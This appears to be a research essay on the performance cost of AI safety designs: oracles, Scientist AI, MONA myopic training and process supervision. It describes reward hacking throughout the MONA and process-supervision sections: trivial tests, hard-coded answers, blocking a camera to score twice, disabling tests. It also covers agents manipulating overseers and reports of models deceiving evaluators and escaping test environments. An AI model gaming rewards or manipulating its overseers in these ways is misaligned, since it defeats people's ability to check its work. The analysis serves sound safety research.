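An oracle can't act, but its answers influence the people who read them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an extremely capable system maximises its reward and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They describe two designs that should remain safe and useful even in that case.

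The counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, the machine withholds the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores it. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise, F is the real outcome, o is the answer and S is a scoring rule. One suitable rule is −(F − o)². If a company's profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the answer 5 has an average penalty of 25 and the answer 10 has an average penalty of 50, so the best score comes from giving the true average.

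A manipulative answer gains nothing under this scheme, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, and an unread answer can't influence them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of what can affect the reward, which shows that the reward doesn't depend on the world in which people read the answer.

An oracle trained only on answers nobody reads gets little training data. If 1 per cent of answers go unread, only one question in 100 yields a training signal, and collecting 10,000 scored answers takes a million questions. Withholding 10 per cent would cut that to 100,000, but users would then lose one answer in ten. They can't put the question to a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Users also have to do whatever settles each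 withheld question. For example, if the machine withholds a prediction about whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must still test the treatment.

Developers could give up less by first training the system on past events, which its answers can't have affected. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a system that plans its answers in an imagined world where nobody reads them, so people can read every answer in the real world. The accuracy of the answers then depends on how well the system models that imagined world.

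With either remedy, the oracle still predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, in a setting where publishing a prediction changed the result. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. Under the formula they used, publishing even a perfect counterfactual prediction would make actual profits 30 per cent higher than predicted, so a company that would otherwise have earned 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. This gap doesn't matter for a warning about a disaster, because the people who read it hope to prove it wrong, but it is a serious drawback for an investor whose rivals use a system that allows for its own influence on the market.

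### Oracles that choose from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a fixed list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, such as yes and no. People read every answer, so the system can learn from every question whose outcome becomes known. It gives up information, because an answer chosen from a list of N carries at most log₂ N bits. That is 1 bit for yes or no, 5 bits for 32 answers and 10 bits for 1,024. A DNA sequence of 100 letters contains 200 bits, and a list of every such sequence would have about 10⁶⁰ entries, far too many for anyone to check.

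Asking several questions doesn't necessarily avoid the limit on message length. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the combined answer might be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Each answer must also be rewarded separately, or the system might gain by spreading a harmful message over several answers.

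Five bits can still be valuable because they are enough to pick the most promising of 32 research projects. But scoring the choice is expensive because the funder needs something to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference, which means paying for two projects to get one training signal. The oracle is also unsuitable for questions where naming an answer helps make it true, such as which share will rise most. It could compete with an unrestricted system at choosing between known options, but not at writing a program or designing a protein.

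### When better advice is enough

Hubinger assessed two other systems that restrict what an AI does for people. In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some data and use transparency tools, which examine the inside of a network, to check that it isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. Hubinger expected training the predictor to be competitive, given the success of the language model GPT-2, but didn't know how many resources it would take to extract the knowledge.

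Hubinger had more doubts about performance. Microscope AI wouldn't help with fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. But if people want advanced AI mainly for a few high-quality decisions, as in running a company or directing AI research, keeping a person in the loop is cheap. Customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate and work with other people.

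Whether human review is worth its cost depends on the size of the decision, as some rough figures show. At $50 an hour, a 30-second approval costs about 42 cents, which is four times the value of a 10-cent action. For a $100,000 decision, a person can spend 40 hours on review at a cost of $2,000, or 2 per cent of the decision's value. A company may face both cases, because one large decision usually leads to thousands of small actions. Better strategy would then have to make up for a rival's cheaper execution. Hubinger points out that people might use what they learn from microscope AI to build other, safe systems for the small tasks.

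STEM AI is a system trained only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It never learns to model people, which should make it less able to deceive them. Hubinger thought this could severely limit its uses, but noted that solving some purely technical problems, such as how proteins fold, might be worth more than any other application of AI. STEM AI also couldn't be trained on much of the human writing that gives current models their broad knowledge.

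Unlike the other proposals in Hubinger's comparison, STEM AI couldn't help with alignment research, because that requires thinking about people. Its discoveries might make advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align. A developer could therefore earn a lot from a safe STEM AI while still putting the world in more danger.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses them to calculate the probability that an answer is true. The researchers argue that this is enough to speed up science, because people can use such probabilities to design experiments without training an agent. This partly addresses Gwern's point about choosing what to learn from. But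 somebody still has to run the experiments, so the system would be slower than an agent that can run them itself.

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computation, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception with more training computation. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely each of an agent's proposed actions is to cause harm and blocks those that are too risky. In that role it wouldn't have to outperform agents, because developers would use the two together.

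LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, has since published a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and 15 co-authors, 2026). The training method distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and never rewards a prediction for its consequences. To cause serious harm, the system would have to give many coordinated dishonest answers. Training offers no incentive for this and penalises the inaccurate probabilities it would require. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

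That conclusion concerns different versions of the same predictor. It implies that developers needn't make the predictor less accurate to make it safe, but an accurate predictor may still be worth less to a customer than an agent that completes the task. LawZero is working on agentic extensions, and acknowledges that its argument doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Bengio notes that the guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor inside an agent. A developer who added agency to regain performance would need a new safety argument for the combined system.

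The results so far are theoretical. The safety argument comes with proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and none of the papers LawZero presents as its research compares Scientist AI's capability with an agent's. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

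A guardrail could take up far less of a person's time than approving every action. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions. In a task of 1,000 actions, it would stop the agent about ten times. If a person took 30 seconds to resolve each case, they would need five minutes, compared with more than eight hours to approve everything. Without that person, wrongful blocks would stop all but about one task in 23,000. The developer would also have to pay for the computation to check every action. The guardrail's safety would depend on how many harmful actions it let through, which developers can learn only by testing a working system.

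### The adoption of agents

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to run as a tool by default, but that has not happened. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. Be Giant reports that by November 2026 the leading models were trained to act and pursue objectives, and that models in controlled tests had deceived their evaluators and escaped their test environments to hack other organisations. Companies have kept building agents despite such failures.

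This is good evidence for Gwern's economic claim, at least for the kinds of work that companies now give to agents. We can learn little from it about the size of the advantage, because customers may switch as readily for a 5 per cent gain as for a 500 per cent gain. Companies have also put much more effort into training agents than into making the best possible adviser. To measure how much an adviser gives up, researchers would have to develop agents and advisers with the same resources and compare them on the same tasks, perhaps with benchmarks of paid work.

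The adoption of agents also doesn't show whether anyone needs the open-ended kind that Drexler argued against. An agent that fixes a program and then stops is one of Drexler's bounded services, even if the model behind it can do many other things. Companies may also keep using agents partly because it is hard to switch back after organising their work around them.

The adoption of agents measures their value to buyers and sellers. A company that drops human approval gets the full benefit of the time it saves, while much of the harm from a serious accident could fall on other people. Every company may therefore profit from using agents even if the public would be better off if companies kept human approval and accepted the delay.

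## What does an agent trained without regard to later outcomes give up?

A developer whose customers want agents can train one myopically, so that no action earns credit for what happens later. This removes the incentive to mislead people now for a higher reward later, for example by disabling a check early in a task in order to cheat afterward. It may also stop the agent from learning good plans, unless an overseer can supply the missing foresight.

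### Replacing outcomes with approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

The second term is what teaches the agent to plan, because an action that makes later success possible gets credit for it. Myopic training drops this term. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind put something else in its place. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and the agent maximises

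r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a problem and then writes a program. It receives a reward of up to 0.1 for valid tests and up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Its programs pass 70 per cent of thorough tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary training counts both rewards when it credits the test-writing step, giving 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.1 for valid tests in both cases, so the agent has no reason to make its tests easier. It also has no reason to make them thorough unless the overseer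 approves of thoroughness.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general result of this kind using a causal diagram, much like one others had used to analyse the counterfactual oracle. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the task, whereas in MONA it has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

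The theorem covers only what the training rewards, so a trained agent could still pursue long-term goals that it acquired in some other way, or happen on a harmful plan in which each step looks good to the overseer. Training also still rewards the agent for making a single action look better than it is.

### Ngo's objection and Shah's replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training would be a severe handicap. When an agent sends an email in ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can wait for the reply before giving a reward, and the training will then credit the email with the result. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email at once. To do this for every action, the supervisor must foresee all the ways in which the agent might achieve good results. Ngo thought this would take a supervisor more intelligent than the agent, perhaps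 by a wide margin. AlphaGo's developers needed only a simple rule for who had won. Ngo estimated that the program would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that the handicap would be significant if people could specify the right reward, but doubted that they could. A small mistake in a reward can let catastrophic behaviour earn a high reward, whereas a small mistake in approval probably won't lead to approval of such behaviour. Shah's example was a well-known boat-racing agent that went round in circles because this earned points, which a person judging each action would not have approved of. Shah also argued that somebody has to predict long-term effects under either method, because nobody can wait 100 years to score an action. Ngo accepted this for plans lasting years or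 decades, which he agreed would need some prediction.

Ngo had another argument, that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. If M is the approval for each action, one can construct the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the weight on later rewards. An ordinary agent that maximises this reward over the whole task behaves just like a myopic agent that maximises M. It follows that short-sighted training needn't produce a short-sighted agent, since an agent may have to think far ahead to work out what the overseer will approve of. Shah agreed, but saw no reason to make the conversion. An overseer who gives approval has already worked out which action deserves the credit, and after the conversion the agent would have to work it out again.

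Shah also suggested that the overseer could wait until the end of the task and review everything that happened before deciding whether to approve each action. This would recover much of the lost information. Ngo replied that it would also bring back the incentive to manipulate the overseer. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the result is excellent, the overseer will approve the whole series, much as ordinary training would have reinforced it. Proponents therefore can't claim that the same method has both the performance gained by looking at outcomes and the safety gained by ignoring them.

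Ngo thought that even an overseer who never sees outcomes could be manipulated. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with propaganda planned for later chapters. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate prediction would contain the propaganda. A prediction vague enough to leave out the propaganda would not let the overseer judge a good plan that depends on details, such as which bolts a rocket will need in several months.

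This argument assumes that the overseer judges actions by predicting their results. Shah replied that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. Both agreed that this was their main disagreement. Shah conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but hoped to keep the overseer ahead of the agent through iterated amplification or debate. If the overseer does have to focus on consequences, myopic training can be only as competitive as the methods that strengthen the overseer.

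### Worse on the training reward, better at the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the coding task described above, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent received a Python problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but ignored whether the tests covered the problem. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the writing of the tests.

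After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent solved the same problem correctly with Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to programs that returned a fixed value.

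The ordinary agent ended with a higher training reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had written. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have concluded that MONA's alignment tax was positive, when it was negative on the real task.

The researchers chose a task in which cheating was easy to produce and easy to see. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at such problems that training couldn't improve it. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to cheating, but the agent learned nothing new from MONA. The reward also included a penalty for long programs, typically between 0.2 and 1 point, which made a trivial program more attractive. The MONA agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA can't prevent this trick,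 because it takes only one step, but the length penalty discouraged it by making such programs too long to be worthwhile.

A developer who noticed ten identical tests could also start rewarding coverage. The unaligned benchmark would be ordinary reinforcement learning with that fix, and it might well match or beat MONA. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can outperform ordinary training when developers miss a flaw in the reward, but the size of the advantage depends on how often they do.

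### How good the approval has to be

The experiment on longer tasks used a simulated grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole. A camera ends the round as soon as it sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once, but it can block the camera with a box and then score with both.

The researchers based approval on how well an agent that already did the task perfectly would do from each situation. They then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer, and varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time did the task as intended, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less consistent, and good performance then required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave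 strong performance without cheating.

Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. But it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval, so a poor overseer may be less safe than no overseer.

These results suggest that a developer could make up for weak approval by letting the training look a little further ahead, but it is hard to know how far is safe. The researchers could identify the safe horizons because they knew what cheating looked like. When they changed the task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe, but a developer doesn't know how many steps an undiscovered trick would take.

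Developers must also decide where approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall as approval depends more on outcomes.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Very safe, but rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
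| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Allows plans the overseer can follow but couldn't have devised |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Allows more plans, but the predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent gains by nudging the overseer into completing a trick |
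| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning, except for tricks the simulation can't reproduce |
| Waits for the real outcome | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the kind of approval in the second row. When the researchers instead let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the result, multi-step reward hacking returned in a loan-decision task where MONA had prevented it. Only the source of the approval had changed and the training was still myopic, so this supports Ngo's side of the dilemma.

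Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the same grid to study approval that a model has to learn. Heath first confirmed the original difference between the ordinary and MONA agents using the MONA team's released data, without fully repeating the training. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

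Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, this is a very large loss of performance from using an imperfect overseer.

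The result is too preliminary to use as an estimate of how much performance MONA gives up. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to cheat. As Heath points out, an agent that can't do anything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

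### The price of an overseer

The MONA experiments gave both methods the same feedback, so they don't measure how much work it takes to produce better approval. A commenter on a blog post also titled *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion small actions. Each action would be about ten tokens long, where tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Other models would oversee the agent by debating each action for 10,000 tokens, so they would produce a thousand times as much text as the agent.

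Shah replied that an agent at that level wouldn't need debate, and that a single step could contain perhaps 100 such actions. If the debate stayed the same length, the overseers would produce only ten times as much text as the agent. But a longer step gives the agent more room to cheat within it. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seems safe and should prevent many simple mistakes. In Ngo's example, the overseer would see that the email had been sent but wouldn't see the reply.

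### Good strategies that nobody understands

In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players. They recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance.

Suppose a Go expert rates each move by the chance of winning if the expert took over afterwards. The expert would normally play move A, which gives a 50 per cent chance, but on comparing the moves rates B at 60 per cent, so MONA learns to play B. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on such ratings does at least as well as the expert. But if a stronger player would win 90 per cent of the time after move C and the expert only 30 per cent, MONA rejects C, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning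 could discover its value by playing on and winning. A related proof shows that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval is ideal, but this means rating each action by how a perfect player would continue.

The agent can still outperform its overseer. It can work faster and on a larger scale than people, and it can propose new strategies and explain why they should work. It loses only the strategies whose value the overseer can't see even with an explanation. None of the MONA experiments measures this loss, because people fully understood the intended strategy in all of them.

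Developers would also lose less in other tasks than Go suggests. Go's rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. An agent trained with MONA gives up both kinds of plan. The loss is therefore clearest in tasks where results are easy to check, which are also the tasks where developers need MONA least.

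### Why its inventors don't recommend it yet

Farquhar and colleagues advise against training current systems with MONA. They think these systems can do only limited harm, and would rather have developers watch for reward hacking and correct the reward when they find it. They expect MONA to become necessary when people can no longer rely on noticing reward hacking. It may be worth using sooner where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

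In the comments on the blog post, Shah wrote that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. That claim is harder to defend now, because Gui found that nearly all current coding models looked for ready-made answers to hard repair tasks. But Gui detected the behaviour, so the advice to monitor and repair may still hold.

In another online discussion, a critic argued that AI companies should spend what they can afford on other safety measures, such as using weaker models where possible. The critic would reconsider if MONA's tax were tiny and there were decent evidence that it prevented catastrophic reward hacking that people couldn't see. A MONA author replied that companies might see the benefit without seeing the problem. Ordinary training might teach a coding agent to leave out error checks because this makes programs faster, and the company might blame the resulting failures on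 the difficulty of anticipating everything. But it would notice if code from a MONA agent caused fewer bugs.

The same author expected a company's first attempt at MONA to work badly, because giving useful approval takes practice. A company that ignores MONA until it needs it may then find the method uncompetitive. In Kokotajlo's terms, this is a problem of date-competitiveness, which earlier research could reduce.

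### Long tasks

MONA's experiments with language models had only two steps, but developers now train agents on tasks with many. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the quality of individual actions before and after such training. The training mainly made agents better at recovering from errors and persisting through long tasks, and did not improve every action.

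Myopic training might teach these skills less well, because their value appears over a series of actions. They matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that makes one mistake in every 100 actions will make two on average in a task of 200 actions, and it must correct them to succeed. But an overseer who sees the history of the task can also reward corrections. Shah gave the example of an agent that clicks on a restaurant's menu when it should be booking a table. Even if the overseer wrongly approved the click, they can still approve of going back.

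MONA has to compete with methods like *ProCredit* (2026), which runs a task's acceptance checks at intermediate points during training and credits each turn with the progress it made. Adding the same information only to the score for the whole attempt did not improve performance. Credit for individual steps therefore seems valuable, which fits Shah's point that approval spares the agent from working out which action deserves the credit. But ProCredit bases that credit on observed results, which MONA forbids. To compete, a MONA overseer would have to predict progress about as well as the checks measure it.

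*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the remedies for agents that deceive over several steps, and says that rewarding only outcomes is a weakness in long tasks. It doesn't measure how much performance would be lost by using MONA on those tasks. When a commenter on the blog post asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to cheat at, the MONA team replied that it had tried more realistic settings, but that even ordinary reinforcement learning over several steps was hard to get working on language models at the time. The team expected this to have become easier by the time of its reply, but its core members had moved on to other work.

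## What does rewarding the reasoning instead of the result cost?

Process supervision does for a model's written reasoning roughly what MONA does for an agent's actions. It also has the best-known claim to a negative alignment tax among the methods that change what earns reward.

### A right answer from a wrong step

In one math word problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day, so he uses 12 masks in two days. A model trained by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, correctly calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that there are "2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12.

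Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution because its final answer, 12, matches the answer key, so training makes both steps more likely. Process supervision marks the first step right and the second wrong. Developers can use either kind of feedback to train a reward model. A process reward model scores each step, and an outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right.

### The safety case

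Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for supervising reasoning in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). They pointed out that engineers who had not seen many similar telescopes succeed still expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan.

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to build AI this way. First, people want help with tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as policy or forecasts over several decades. Second, any measure of results invites reward hacking, while a component rewarded for doing a job people understand has no final score to game. A capable enough system could take reward hacking as far as corrupting institutions.

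Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system to improve one overall score, can almost always do better on that score than process supervision. In image recognition and language processing, end-to-end training far outperformed the earlier structured systems on standard benchmarks. They therefore expected process supervision to be most useful where results are hard to measure, but most experiments since then have used mathematics, where results are easy to measure.

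### Grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 7,000 school word problems. For the purest form of outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that ended in the right answer. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. They then added reward models, first to choose among 96 answers to each test problem and later to train the model further.

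| Training | How one of 96 answers was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers only | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
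| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process supervision made the reasoning much more reliable, with little or no loss of accuracy in final answers. The figures for wrong steps are rough, because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. In the first row, the figure is 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

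The main drawback of rewarding the reasoning was the extra human labour. Marking an answer takes one to four tokens of human input per question, whereas a written solution takes hundreds. A developer who cares only about final answers would need much more human work to get about the same accuracy.

The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at avoiding wrong steps. It was trained on labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right, yet its scores agreed with those labels 77 per cent of the time and with people's judgements of individual steps 85 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. If manipulating users raises the ratings they give, training a model on those ratings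 does not favour good conduct in the same way.

The last row of the table comes closest to what Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind. At each point in a solution, the model proposed 96 possible next steps, and training reinforced the one that the process reward model scored highest. With only one answer per problem, the finished model got 34.4 per cent wrong, compared with 31.2 per cent for the model trained on the outcome reward model. This gap of about three points disappeared with 96 attempts per problem.

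Even this method relied on outcomes. People had marked the steps of only 1,560 solutions, so the researchers built the process reward model by further training the outcome reward model. They also used final-answer accuracy to decide which round of training to keep.

### The claim of a negative tax

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used far more human judgement on harder problems. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27.

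For each of 500 test problems, the model wrote 1,860 solutions and each method picked one. The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2 per cent of the time, the outcome reward model 72.4 per cent and a majority vote 69.6 per cent. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualifies this with "at least in the math domain".

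The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data, probably because a label on a wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake is. The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers. A small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them.

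This is good evidence that step labels help reward models judge mathematics better. It is much weaker evidence about training the model that writes the solutions, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. That model stayed the same throughout, and the reward models only chose among its solutions.

The difference matters because reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. Suppose one solution in 100,000 contains a wrong step that the reward model scores as perfect. With 1,860 solutions per problem, such a step would appear in about 2 per cent of problems. Reinforcement learning would reward the model each time it wrote one, which could make a rare mistake common.

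The reported tax also leaves out the large expenses of labeling and repeated sampling. OpenAI collected more than a million step labels, including those it later discarded, and few customers would pay for 1,860 attempts at a problem. A LessWrong post, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objects that the experiments measured capability and supported the safety benefit only by analogy. Until someone measures the method's safety, a negative tax is only half of a competitiveness argument.

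### Why DeepSeek rewarded final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a large scale and chose to reward outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a first model, R1-Zero, with rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The developers did not restrict the content of the reasoning, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back.

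*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects developed, describes a team that tried process reward models early in its project and gave them up for several reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned reward model also leads to reward hacking, and having to retrain it complicates the work.

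Reward hacking can affect models that score outcomes as well as those that score steps, and DeepSeek avoided all neural reward models for reasoning tasks. A rule that compares a number with an answer key is hard to fool, but when a network estimates whether something is right, the model being trained can learn to exploit the network's mistakes. DeepSeek's experience is therefore strongest as evidence against process supervision where an exact check exists.

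Where the result can't be checked automatically, as in writing, outcome supervision has the same weakness. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because more training on them seemed to cause reward hacking. A developer deciding how to train a model for tasks like writing can learn little from R1-Zero's success at mathematics.

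DeepSeek's decision is compatible with the OpenAI result, because a judge that chooses well among existing solutions can still be a poor training target. *VeriGate* (2026) describes later work similarly. Process reward models help a model learn faster by identifying which steps deserve credit, but a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their errors.

### When step labels bring outcomes back

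Human step labels are expensive, so researchers often produce them automatically. A common method is to take a solution up to a given step, have a model finish it several times, and calculate

label = completions that reach the right answer ÷ completions tried

In the mask problem, suppose 7 of 8 completions reach 12 after the correct first step, giving it a label of 0.875. By the end of the nonsensical second step, the model has already written 12, so all 8 completions reach 12 and that step gets a higher label, 1.

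This happens because the label measures the chance of success from that point on, which ordinary reinforcement learning also estimates when it credits an action with later rewards. The method spreads the outcome over the steps. That may well improve performance, but the gain comes from outcome supervision, so it can't show that developers could stop using outcomes without losing anything.

Some methods reward both the reasoning and the result. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) scores each step and adds a discounted reward for a correct final answer. A bad step can therefore still receive a high reward if the final answer is correct.

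In mathematics this is fairly harmless, because the model can't alter the answer key. But an agent may be able to alter whatever measures its success. For example, if a coding agent disables a test, more of its completions will pass, so the step that disabled the test will get a high label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct, so researchers estimate its correctness from the eventual outcome. Automatic labels therefore tend to depend on outcomes in the tasks where that is most dangerous.

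The term "process supervision" now covers both versions. The blog post *Thoughts on process-based supervision* gives MONA as a newer name for the safety idea, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude several automatic labelling methods from MONA because those methods use observed results. Making the labels independent of outcomes is not enough by itself, since the ordinary agents in the MONA experiments cheated even with the same step-level rewards. Evidence for the safer version has to come from training in which outcomes have no influence, either through the labels or through later rewards.

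Even OpenAI's human labels were slightly compromised by that standard. The labellers knew the correct final answer, and most of the solutions they saw had failed to reach it. But they still had to find the faulty step themselves, and they could have marked down the nonsense in the mask problem.

### Other ways to judge a step

Researchers can also make labels by planting errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) corrupts one step of a solution, recomputes the rest to match, and labels everything from the corrupted step onward as wrong. If the planted error is 3 × 2 = 5, the next step becomes 5 × 2 = 10, which is correct arithmetic but is still labeled wrong. These labels take little effort to produce and don't depend on whether a solution succeeds, but researchers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

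Formal verification tools, which check reasoning by strict rules, also provide labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* goes further and replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared description of its inputs and outputs. This avoids the weakness that deterred DeepSeek, but only for properties a program can check.

For other kinds of reasoning, developers can write down criteria. *VersaPRM* (2025) counts a step as good if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and a reasonable way to approach the problem. A step that would take a lot of effort to verify counts as bad, even if it is correct. This rule keeps judgements reliable but gives up some correct steps, much as MONA gives up moves whose value the overseer can't see.

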